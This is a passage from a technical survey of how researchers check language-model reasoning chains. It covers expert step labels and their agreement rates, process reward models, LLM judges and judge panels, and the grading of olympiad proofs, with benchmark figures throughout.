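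For ProcessBench, three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three had given the same verdict. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They lost about 30% of solutions over the whole process.

Among the retained solutions, the first three experts agreed on 96% of the error-free solutions to grade school problems, but on only 48% of the faulty solutions in the hardest set. Faulty solutions are harder to agree on partly because the experts must agree on where the error is, as well as whether there is one.

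Verdicts on whole solutions avoid that problem. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts, mostly former olympiad contestants or national finalists, grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had missed, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is (1 − p)² + p². Setting this to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate could be higher, since two people can easily miss the same subtle mistake.

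Review can raise quality, but it is slow. In Hard2Verify, the average response took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The project had 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and took more than 500 hours of work for 200 responses.

### Unsupported facts in question answering

REVEAL suggests that older models were better at drawing conclusions than at supplying facts. Annotators found 98.6% of steps relevant and 87.5% of inferences correct, but the retrieved paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps. A faulty inference appeared in 18.5% of chains, and 77.3% contained at least one fact without full support.

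The second figure overstates how often the models were wrong, because a true statement counted as unsupported if the search missed the right paragraph. The researchers checked 40 unsupported steps by hand and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. Also, a quarter of the questions asked for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, and Wikipedia seldom has the information to settle those.

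These percentages cover chains with both right and wrong answers, so they do not show how often a correct answer comes from a faulty chain. The models tested also predate reasoning models. The more lasting lesson is that a checker that looked only at logic would have missed most of the chains with problems.

### Faulty steps behind correct answers in mathematics

ProcessBench measures how many solutions with correct answers contain an error, using solutions drawn from four sets of problems.

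| Problem set | Level | Correct answers checked | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High school competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

In Omni-MATH, the hardest set, a correct answer was slightly more likely than not to come with a faulty solution. Only a little of the increase in faults from GSM8K arises because harder problems need longer solutions, which offer more chances to go wrong. GSM8K solutions had about five steps, so their fault rate of 3.5% corresponds to a pass rate of about 99.3% per step if steps are independent. At that rate, only about 5.5% of Omni-MATH solutions, which had roughly eight steps, would contain an error. Individual steps must have been much less reliable on the harder problems.

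The percentages have several limitations. All twelve models are open-weight and date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the overall share of faulty solutions in ProcessBench does not estimate how often the models err. They also balanced the sample to avoid drawing too heavily on the weakest or strongest models. The rates in the table therefore describe a mixture of models, although faults became more common on harder problems for every model.

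Experts disagreed more often about faulty solutions than sound ones, so discarding disputed cases probably removed a larger share of the faulty ones, and the true rates may be higher than reported. However, a grader who tolerates small gaps would report lower rates than a stricter one.

Newer models give better answers, but their correct answers can still rest on faulty reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues asked models from 2025 for full proofs on 112 competition problems that also have a final answer. Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. A correct answer can therefore be much stronger evidence of a correct proof from one model than from another, even on the same kind of problem.

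### How small error rates add up

A model can get most steps right and still produce few fully correct solutions. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps of a solution are right with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step solution is fully correct about 36% of the time.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
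| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Under the same assumption, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes. The first error falls at step k with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). If p is 95%, 40% of solutions have gone wrong by the tenth step.

Real errors are not independent, because they cluster in hard problems. Suppose half of a model's twenty-step solutions are perfect and the other half have a 90% chance of being right at each step. The average is still 95% per step, but about 56% of the solutions are right throughout, compared with 36% if errors were independent. The simple formula helps explain why long solutions are fragile, but its predictions can be far off.

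Experts marked 1,080 (58%) of the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify as correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. It also wrote the most steps of the three models.

If errors were independent and each step had a 60% chance of being correct, fewer than one of 72 ten-step solutions would be perfect, which is even worse than the actual result. The labeling rule helps explain the pattern, because every step that depends on an earlier error counts as wrong. A single mistake at the sixth step of a ten-step proof can therefore leave five steps marked right and five marked wrong. A step score just above 50% is compatible with proofs that start well and fail around the middle, and Pandit and colleagues found that errors typically appeared after the first few steps. If they had judged later steps only by whether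 they followed from their premises, Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have earned a higher step score and the same 4 perfect solutions.

### Diagnosis, law and code

Outside mathematics, a correct conclusion can also rest on bad evidence or a mistaken mechanism. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) studied diagnosis of air-handling equipment faults and respiratory disease, and legal judgments about insider trading. A model had to identify the evidence, infer a mechanism from it and then reach a conclusion. The researchers measured how many correct conclusions came with at least one confirmed reasoning error.

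They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways. Across the three fields, the rate was:

- 19.1% after the model imitated chains from a larger model
- 15.7% after it trained on its own attempts as corrected by the larger model
- 4.4% after training with CausalOPD, which finds the first wrong step in an attempt and trains the model to continue correctly from there

An automatic scorer produced these figures by comparing each chain with a reference. Three human raters checked 150 chains per field and agreed with the scorer on 90.8% to 92.4% of them. The scorer and the raters disagreed on more than 4.4% of chains, so that exact value is less certain than the large drop from 19.1%.

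The study also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model, without special training. It reached the correct diagnosis in 84.1% of the medical cases, but only 59.9% of its chains passed at every step. So in at least 24% of cases, it gave the right diagnosis with a chain that did not fully pass. Some of those chains may contain no outright error, because a chain also fails if the scorer cannot confirm a step or if a required part is missing.

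For programming, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, assembled CodeRQ-Bench, a collection of 732 reasoning chains with expert labels. Each label covers a whole chain. Experts found the reasoning incorrect in:

- 160 of 230 chains for writing code, by DeepSeek-R1
- 90 of 111 chains for fixing problems in real software projects, by DeepSeek-R1
- 27 of 139 chains for summarizing code, by GPT-4o
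- 99 of 252 chains for detecting bugs, by GPT-4o

These counts include chains that led to wrong outputs, so they don't measure how often working code comes from faulty reasoning. The labels can still be used to test how closely experts agree. For the summarizing and bug-detection sets, three experts wrote guidelines together and then labeled every chain separately. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which also has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 for summarizing and 0.95 for bug detection. Deciding whether a short chain is sound as a whole seems much easier than labeling each step, though the tasks and annotators differ too much from REVEAL's for a direct comparison.

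### Training on answers and training on steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested whether rewarding only correct answers leaves more faults in the chains, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For each trained version, annotators read 200 solutions with correct answers and looked for the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if its content was wrong or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

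One version was prompted with only five worked examples and then trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer. Of its correct answers, 12.4% had a faulty chain. The rate was 3.8% for another version, which was trained first to imitate human solutions and then with a process reward model. The gap in wrong answers was smaller, with 16.6% for the first version and 12.9% for the second.

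The lowest rate in the study was 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. The version that achieved it had also imitated human solutions, but it used a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The reward model's scores agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. The researchers caution that this may be specific to GSM8K, where a bad step usually makes the final answer wrong.

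Imitating human solutions also made a large difference. A version that first imitated them and then trained on correct answers alone had a faulty-reasoning rate of 3.7%, compared with 12.4% for a version that skipped the imitation. Both versions chose among 96 attempts using a reward model trained on answers. The experiment therefore does not show that step-by-step rewards are the only way to get sound reasoning chains.

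The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% is an average of two annotators' labels. The rate is 2.1% if both annotators must find a mistake and 22.8% if only one must. For the 3.8%, the range is 0.5% to 7.1%. Because the ranges overlap, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Compared with imitating a larger model, rewarding only the conclusion raised the share of correct conclusions from 68.2% to 70.5% but lowered the share of fully correct chains from 52.6% to 48.1%. Rewarding the steps as well raised both, to 77.1% and 64.4%.

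### Labels for newer models

Expert labels lag behind the models that people use. *FaithSieve* (2026), published in August, introduced two sets of proofs in which experts had marked the first error, but GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had written all the proofs. For problems from AIME 2026, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) relied on a panel of language models to find the defects. Strict grading takes over an hour per proof, so a set of expert labels can easily be out of date by the time it appears.

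Counting tasks offer newer evidence, since a reader can easily see whether a model has counted. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) estimated the longest list each model could count reliably. On lists longer than that, models gave 80 correct answers, 30 of them without completing a count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Nothing in that chain supports the number, but an annotator looking only for false statements would find none.

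## Automated scoring of steps

Labeling each proof in Hard2Verify took more than two and a half hours of expert work, and a training run can produce millions of chains. Researchers therefore leave most scoring to programs and models, and use expert labels mainly to evaluate those scorers. This section describes the methods roughly in the order researchers adopted them.

| Method | Input | Output |
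|---|---|---|
| Entailment or similarity score | A step, plus the question or the earlier steps | A number for how well the texts fit together |
| Information gain | The question, a step and the correct answer | The step's contribution to the answer, in bits |
| Process reward model | The question and the chain so far | A score for each step, usually from 0 to 1 |
| Judge | The question and the chain | A verdict on each step, or the position of the first error |
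| Panel of judges | The question and the chain | One combined list of faults |

### Balanced F1

If most steps are correct, a scorer that approves everything will agree with the experts most of the time. To avoid rewarding this, researchers measure accuracy on correct steps and on faulty steps separately, then take the harmonic mean. Pandit and colleagues call the result balanced F1. For a scorer that passes a share C of the correct steps and catches a share F of the faulty ones:

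balanced F1 = 2CF / (C + F)

If a judge passes 95% of good steps and catches 30% of bad ones, the harmonic mean of the two rates is 2 × 0.95 × 0.30 / 1.25, or about 46%. Their ordinary average is 62.5%. If nine steps in ten are good, the judge agrees with the experts on 88.5% of steps. Scored by the harmonic mean, a judge that approves everything gets 0, and one that flips a coin for each step gets 50%.

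ProcessBench, in which experts marked only the first error, applies the same formula to whole solutions. A scorer gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies the step with the first error, and for a sound solution only if it reports no error. Guessing does much worse on this task because there are many steps to choose from. On the scale of 0 to 100 used from here on, a 60 for finding first errors is therefore a better result than a 60 for judging steps one at a time.

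### Entailment and similarity scores

ROSCOE (Golovneva et al., 2022) and ReCEval (Prasad et al., 2023) are two early sets of measures for scoring reasoning chains. Both use entailment models, small neural networks that read two texts together and estimate whether the second follows from the first. Developers had trained these networks for other purposes, such as checking a claim against a source. ROSCOE and ReCEval use them to estimate whether a step follows from the question or an earlier step. ROSCOE also measures how similar texts are by converting each one to a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

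Similarity scores can detect an off-topic step, but they are poor at detecting a wrong number. "Two notebooks leave 24 pounds" looks almost the same as "two notebooks leave 21 pounds", although only the second is true of Ana's purchase.

Entailment models are better at checking facts than inferences. In their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results on REVEAL, the collection of general-knowledge chains with expert labels. An entailment model did well at checking facts against evidence, but it was more than 10 points less accurate than prompted language models at judging logic. They conclude that entailment models trained on ordinary sentence pairs may not be suitable for judging validity.

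When the correct solution has a simple structure, a program can score the steps without neural networks. For example, it can represent an arithmetic word problem as a graph of quantities and operations, then check whether each step matches a link. According to the survey, this may not work for commonsense questions or harder mathematics, which have no obvious graph.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how much easier a step makes it to predict the correct answer. It needs two predictors. One, written g, learns to predict the answer from the question and the step. The other, g′, learns to predict it from the question alone. The gain is:

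log g(answer given question and step) − log g′(answer given question)

Suppose g′ assigns "7 pens and 2 notebooks" a probability of 0.2 given only the question about Ana, and g assigns it 0.8 given the question and a step that narrows the options. The gain is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.2 = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Rewriting 3p + 5n = 31 as 5n + 3p = 31 should leave the probability at 0.2, for a gain of zero. A misleading step that lowers the probability to 0.1 has a gain of −1 bit.

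Researchers can score a whole chain by comparing the probability of the right answer before and after each step. If one step raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 and the next from 0.4 to 0.8, each contributes 1 bit because each doubles the probability, even though the first adds 20 percentage points and the second adds 40.

The formula measures usefulness, so it can reward an invalid step. The bare assertion "so she bought 7 pens and 2 notebooks" could raise the probability from 0.2 to nearly 1, a gain of about 2.3 bits. The formula can also give a good step almost no credit. If the predictor already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, no step can gain more than about 0.07 bits. Prasad and colleagues used information gain to help assess validity, but combined it with entailment models.

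A related method needs no answer key. It uses the model's uncertainty as it writes each step, measured by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The method treats a step as more likely to be right when this uncertainty is low, so it can misjudge steps because models are sometimes confident and wrong.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is usually a language model with a small extra network in place of the part that predicts the next word. At the end of each step, this network converts the model's internal state into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a pass or a fail. The model takes little compute to run because it processes the chain once and generates no text. Training it requires many chains with labeled steps.

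Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels. The human labels came from PRM800K, the collection behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*. For the second source, a language model judge checked each step. The third source needs only an answer key:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model finish it eight times from that point.
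3. Compare the eight final answers with the key.
4. Use the share of right answers as the label, or pass the step if at least one answer is right.

This method estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, so a false step can score highly. In the Euclid example, the false line 1071 = 2 × 462 + 105 still leads to the right answer if every later division is correct. All eight continuations could succeed, and the false line would then score 8 out of 8, the same as the true one.

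Correct steps can also be labelled incorrect. If a problem is so hard that the model reaches the right answer only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The label then depends on luck and on the skill of the model that finishes the solution. Requiring more than one success would reject even more correct steps. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, up to seven successes out of eight, and found that requiring only one worked best.

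The researchers then trained scorers on the three kinds of labels, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tested each scorer on ProcessBench and on best-of-eight, a task in which a model writes eight solutions, the scorer picks one, and only the chosen solution's final answer counts.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
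| Continuations (Math-Shepherd, an older public set) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (new set) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge (same solutions as the new set) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results at finding errors and used the least data, even though they covered only problems from the MATH set. Continuation labels did better on grade school problems but much worse on olympiad problems. Among the three newer or human-labeled sets, the order reverses for best-of-eight, but the differences are small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers did better than any of the scorers, at 66.2%.

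Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that best-of-eight rewards right answers however the model reached them. A strict scorer can do worse on this task by rejecting a right answer with faulty steps. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, a scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2% of solutions with right answers but faulty steps, compared with 28.2% for the scorer trained on human labels.

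Combining the two methods helped. The researchers kept a solution for training only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This filter discarded about 60% of the new set, yet a scorer trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter to train a larger scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 on ProcessBench.

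On Hard2Verify, the same model scored only 37.3 at finding the first error. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step, it scored 35.5, well below the 50 expected from random guessing. A scorer can fall below 50 if it approves nearly every step or rejects nearly every step, so reversing its verdicts would not necessarily help.

Several differences between the benchmarks could explain the drop. Hard2Verify uses recent olympiad problems, and 78.5% of its solutions answer open-ended questions, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Its solutions average about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 for the olympiad problems in ProcessBench. The Hard2Verify solutions also come from stronger models, whose mistakes may be subtler, and the experts who judged them were stricter about gaps in a proof. The experiment does not separate these causes, but it shows that a high score on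 short solutions to older problems does not reliably predict performance on long proofs.

### Scoring errors that the model repairs

Most process reward models have no explicit way to represent a mistake that the model later corrects. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this with two probabilities for each step. The break probability, α, is the chance that the step introduces an error into a sound argument. The repair probability, β, is the chance that it fixes or replaces an unsound one. If v is the probability that the argument was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is:

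v(1 − α) + (1 − v)β

Suppose a chain about Ana starts with v = 1 and then falsely states that she bought 2 pens and 5 notebooks. If the break probability is 0.9, v falls to 0.1. The next step states that she bought more pens than notebooks and corrects the answer. With a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of a new error, v rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The score after the false claim stays low, so the method still records the mistake, but later steps can score high.

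The training combines human labels for steps with more plentiful labels for whole solutions. Each final label affects the break and repair estimates for all earlier steps. On average across its tests, the method did 5.6% better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM when guiding a search for solutions and 2.1% better when used in reinforcement learning.

These gains show that the scores help in reaching answers, but not that they identify the right steps as broken or repaired. The labels in PRM800K stop at the first error, so they offer little direct evidence of what a repair looks like. The model must learn this largely from final outcomes, where errors that happen to cancel can again go unnoticed. Gan and colleagues reduce this problem by using outcome data that a language model judge has already filtered.

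### Judges

A language model can act as a judge without special training. A researcher gives it the question, the chain and written instructions, and it can reason about each step before giving its verdict. It can also explain what is wrong, whereas a process reward model returns only a number.

When Zheng and colleagues introduced ProcessBench in 2024, the best judges already outscored the reward models tested. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The best existing reward model scored 42.1, and one the researchers trained on human labels scored 56.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that judges benefit because they can think before deciding.

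The judges' scores differed more on harder material. On Hard2Verify's step-by-step task, GPT-5 scored 85.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 60.4. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 24.7. Weak judges failed mostly by accepting incorrect steps, and the weakest approved almost every step.

Pandit and colleagues give an example in which the judge was Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance. It approved a proof step that claimed two expressions were equal for every input but showed it for only one. It also approved an argument by cases that left out one of the cases. Both steps contain true statements but fail to establish their conclusions, so a judge that only looks for false sentences will miss faults of this kind.

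Judges performed considerably better with more reasoning. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference. If a model usually misses a subtle error when judging quickly, the majority vote will usually be wrong too.

A judge's performance also depends on whether it is asked to name the first error directly or to grade every step and let a program find the first failure. Grading every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding first errors from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues found that stronger models tended to gain from grading every step, and they recommend testing both methods for each judge.

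Judges can also miss errors in their own work. Of the three models that wrote the proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own proofs. GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so self-favoritism is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On most problems, however, each model correctly judged a larger share of its own steps than it had written correctly. This suggests that checking a proof is often easier than writing one, although the two shares measure different things.

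### Weak judges and persuasive chains

Showing a judge more reasoning can make it less accurate. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (April 2026), Tu, Ni and Bi asked judges whether an answer was right, with and without the reasoning chain visible. The judges assessed only the answer, not each step, and had to decide without writing any reasoning of their own.

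In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The table shows how often each of four judges accepted its answers. The balanced F1 scores are calculated here from the study's error rates, with answers treated in the same way as steps.

| Judge | Accepted without chain | Accepted with chain | Balanced F1 without chain | Balanced F1 with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 63 | 25 |
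| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 78 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 69 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 80 | 70 |

Reading the chain misled the weakest judge badly. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to name the woman in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Its chain first placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a plausible story about the wrong person. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading it. Reading the chain helped DeepSeek-V3.1 find mistakes it had otherwise missed.

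Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched the truth 84.0% of the time with the chain and 75.8% without it. But its balanced F1 fell because it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Rejecting more answers improved its overall agreement because most of the answers were wrong.

The opposite happened on grade school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were right. When Qwen3-8B could see the chain, it accepted 99% of all the answers, and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. Judged by agreement alone, this would look like a large improvement, but the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 60% to about 13%. Those two shares are rough because there were only 30 wrong answers.

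Tu and colleagues also tested what made the chains persuasive. Inserting true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, made nearly all judges accept fewer answers. On a set where 44.8% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B accepted 91.0% of all answers with the original chains, 61.0% with the irrelevant facts at the start and 86.0% with them at the end. The answers were the same each time, so the judge was responding to how smoothly the chain read.

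Even strong judges were more likely to accept answers that came with chains from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B. The effect may be smaller for a judge that grades each step, particularly if it can reason first. But a judge that cannot tell whether an answer is right often cannot check the steps either.

### Panels of judges

Several judges may catch errors that one would miss. *Reasoning Jury*, a paper from August 2026, tests panels of language models in two phases. First, each judge reads the problem and the chain independently and lists specific faults, with the step, the severity and a quotation as evidence. The panel then combines the lists in one of two ways:

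- In consolidation, one model rereads the chain, checks every reported fault and writes a final list.
- In deliberation, the judges debate the faults. A moderator, who cannot see the problem or the chain, chooses who speaks and decides when to stop.

A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 on Hard2Verify after deliberation, and judging the benchmark's 200 proofs cost $12.35. A single pass by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and cost $79.13. With consolidation, the panel scored 80.3 and cost $6.50.

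The panel scored 1.6 points lower than GPT-5.4, which scored 83.9 on its own. That gap is smaller than the margin of error on GPT-5.4's score (±2.8 points), so the two performed about equally well. The paper's detailed cost comparison covers only Opus 4.6, so the size of any saving over GPT-5.4 is unclear. A panel of GPT-5.4 and four other models scored 84.4, hardly better than GPT-5.4 alone.

Part of the cheap panel's gain may come from the instructions. The prompt in *Reasoning Jury* instructs judges to leave out any fault they cannot describe specifically, while the simpler prompt from Hard2Verify requires a verdict on every step.

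| Scorer | Score with Hard2Verify's prompt | Score with *Reasoning Jury*'s prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 65.4 to 69.3 in four runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 73.7 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | Not tested | 82.3 |

The panel scored 13 points higher than its best member did with the stricter prompt, but only about 8 points higher than the same model scored alone in the earlier study. Opus 4.6 might also have done better with the simpler prompt. It scored 73.7, passing about 90% of correct steps and catching 62.5% of faulty ones, so it had more to gain from reporting more faults than from being more careful about reporting them.

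Most of the panel's improvement came from pooling the judges' reports. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 without any discussion when a single judge's report was enough to fail a step. When at least two had to agree, they scored 67.4, no better than one judge alone. Each copy caught slightly more than half of the faulty steps, but they often caught different ones, so requiring agreement discarded many correct reports. This fits the earlier finding that majority voting helped gpt-oss-20b only a little.

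The copies missed some of the same faulty steps. If their misses had been independent, pooling would have caught about 90% of the faulty steps, but it caught 74%. Deliberation raised this to 79% in the panel of gpt-oss-120b copies. It did not help a panel of three copies of a weaker model, which scored 73.5 with pooling alone and 72.5 with deliberation.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger models. The scores also come from proofs written for a reader, which are tidier than raw reasoning chains. On DeltaBench, a collection of long chains from models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.4 scored 61.8, the cheap panel 61.5 and Opus 4.6 58.4.

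In DeltaBench, models judge sections instead of single steps, and the labels cover unhelpful sections as well as wrong ones, so the different task may explain part of the drop. Even so, the results are discouraging for grading raw chains. Human annotators found faults in only 17% of the sections that GPT-5.4 flagged. The published scores imply that about 11% of all sections were faulty, which is how often random flagging would have been right.

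### Faults found by a panel in AIME 2026 chains

*Reasoning Jury* also applies a panel to chains that have no human labels. Nemotron-3-super, an open-weight model from Nvidia, attempted each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 64 times and got 80% of the answers right. Its 1,920 chains averaged about 13,000 tokens. A panel of four other models reported an average of:

- 0.99 defects per chain with a correct answer, of which 0.17 were "fatal"
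- 4.86 defects per chain with a wrong answer, of which 2.31 were "fatal"

Language models found all these defects, and no person checked them. The panel reported at least a minor defect in 505 of the 1,536 chains with correct answers, about a third. Those chains averaged around three defects each, so the average of one across all correct chains does not describe a typical chain. The counts also include errors that the model later corrected. Under the instructions, an error is "fatal" if it is a false rule or fact that another model might learn from the chain, even if it did not change the answer.

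The panel flagged 372 of the 384 chains with wrong answers, even though it did not have the answer key. This suggests that its reports were not random, but it is weaker evidence that they were accurate, since a judge that worked out the right answer could tell that a chain had failed without finding the step that went wrong.

A further experiment tested whether the descriptions were informative. Nemotron-3-super retried the problem for each of the 877 flagged chains. It got 71.2% right when given only a list of the steps the panel had flagged, and 76.2% when also given the explanation and severity of each defect. The fuller feedback corrected 181 wrong answers instead of 146, and made 18 right answers wrong instead of 27. At least some of the explanations must have contained useful information, though a model can benefit from a list of criticisms that includes some mistakes.

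### Scorers built for one criterion

Researchers often use one scorer for several criteria, so it matters whether a scorer that is good at judging one criterion is also good at judging another. PRMBench (Song et al., 2025) helps to test this. A language model inserts errors of known types into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people then check the results. Some errors make one step contradict another, which is a failure of validity. Others remove a premise that a later step needs, which is a failure of coherence.

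Inserting errors into reasoning chains gives researchers many examples of each fault, including faults that rarely occur naturally. Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make, so a scorer that does well on PRMBench may not do as well on real chains.

Lee and Hockenmaier found from PRMBench results that scorers good at detecting invalid steps also tend to detect incoherent ones. However, the comparison covers models of very different ability, and a stronger model may simply be better at both tasks. The result therefore does not show that training a scorer to detect one type of fault would teach it to detect the other.

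Scorers transfer less well between validity and usefulness, and the evidence is stronger because Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on different labels. Scorers trained on labels for the chance of success were poor at finding faulty steps. Training only on solutions where both kinds of label agreed produced a better scorer, so the two criteria can support each other even though one cannot replace the other.

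The difference also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole chain. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense. But if each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last score already reflects the earlier steps. If ten steps each score 90%, multiplying gives 35%, although the estimated chance of success after the last step is still 90%. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for scorers trained on continuations, while multiplying or taking the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from humans or judges.

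## Checking whole proofs by marking scheme, logic and proof checker

A proof can fail without containing a false step, for example by leaving out a case. Scoring each step may miss this, so mathematicians grade a proof as a whole. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check it instead. As in Hard2Verify, olympiad graders see only the response, not the reasoning chain.

### Marks from 0 to 7

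The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) both set six problems worth 7 points each, for a maximum of 42. A marking scheme lists what a complete solution must establish and how many points each part earns.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, use Problem 1 of USAMO 2025 as an example. It asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d once the odd number n is large enough. For k = 2, the first few cases look promising:

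- 7² = 49 = 3 × 14 + 7, so the digits in base 14 are 3 and 7.
- 9² = 81 = 4 × 18 + 9, so the digits in base 18 are 4 and 9.
- 11² = 121 = 5 × 22 + 11, so the digits in base 22 are 5 and 11.

A solution that lists these cases and concludes that the digits keep growing contains only true statements, but it proves just three cases. A proof has to cover every odd n:

n² = (n − 1)/2 × 2n + n

Because n is odd, (n − 1)/2 is a whole number, so the two digits are (n − 1)/2 and n. Both are greater than d once n is greater than 2d + 1.

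A marker would check where the solution uses the fact that n is odd, because the claim is false for even numbers. For example, 8² = 64 = 4 × 16 + 0, which ends in 0 in base 16. An argument that also worked for even n would prove something false, so it must have a gap.

The marking scheme for the full problem awards one point for an expression for each digit in base 2n. Ospanov and colleagues penalized faults in such basic parts more heavily because later parts depend on them.

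Research mathematics has no marking schemes. When experts met at Harvard for two days to grade research proofs by AI models, they accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Journals apply a similar standard when they accept a paper "with minor revisions". According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, some of the proofs were borderline, which left some doubt about the final scores.

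### From USAMO 2025 to IMO 2026

In spring 2025, models that did well on final-answer contests still wrote poor proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark several reasoning models' full solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. *MathArena* (2025), which introduced an evaluation project based at ETH Zurich, reported that even the best models scored below 25% on these problems.

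A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on USAMO 2026, or 40 points out of 42. Enterprise DNA reported this MathArena result, along with 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable, because experts marked the 2025 solutions and a jury of three language models marked the 2026 ones.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena's jury procedure. Each model gives the proof a mark from 0 to 7. If the marks differ by at most two points, the lowest one counts, so marks of 7, 6 and 5 give a 5. If they differ by more, as with 7, 7 and 3, the models read one another's assessments and mark the proof again, and the lowest new mark counts. Taking the lowest mark helps offset generous grading.

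Moshkov and colleagues entered a system built on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra in IMO 2026. Official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. A model jury also graded the proofs, following a version of MathArena's procedure without official solutions or marking schemes. It was more generous, giving about 32 points, and all the extra points were for the two problems the system had failed to solve.

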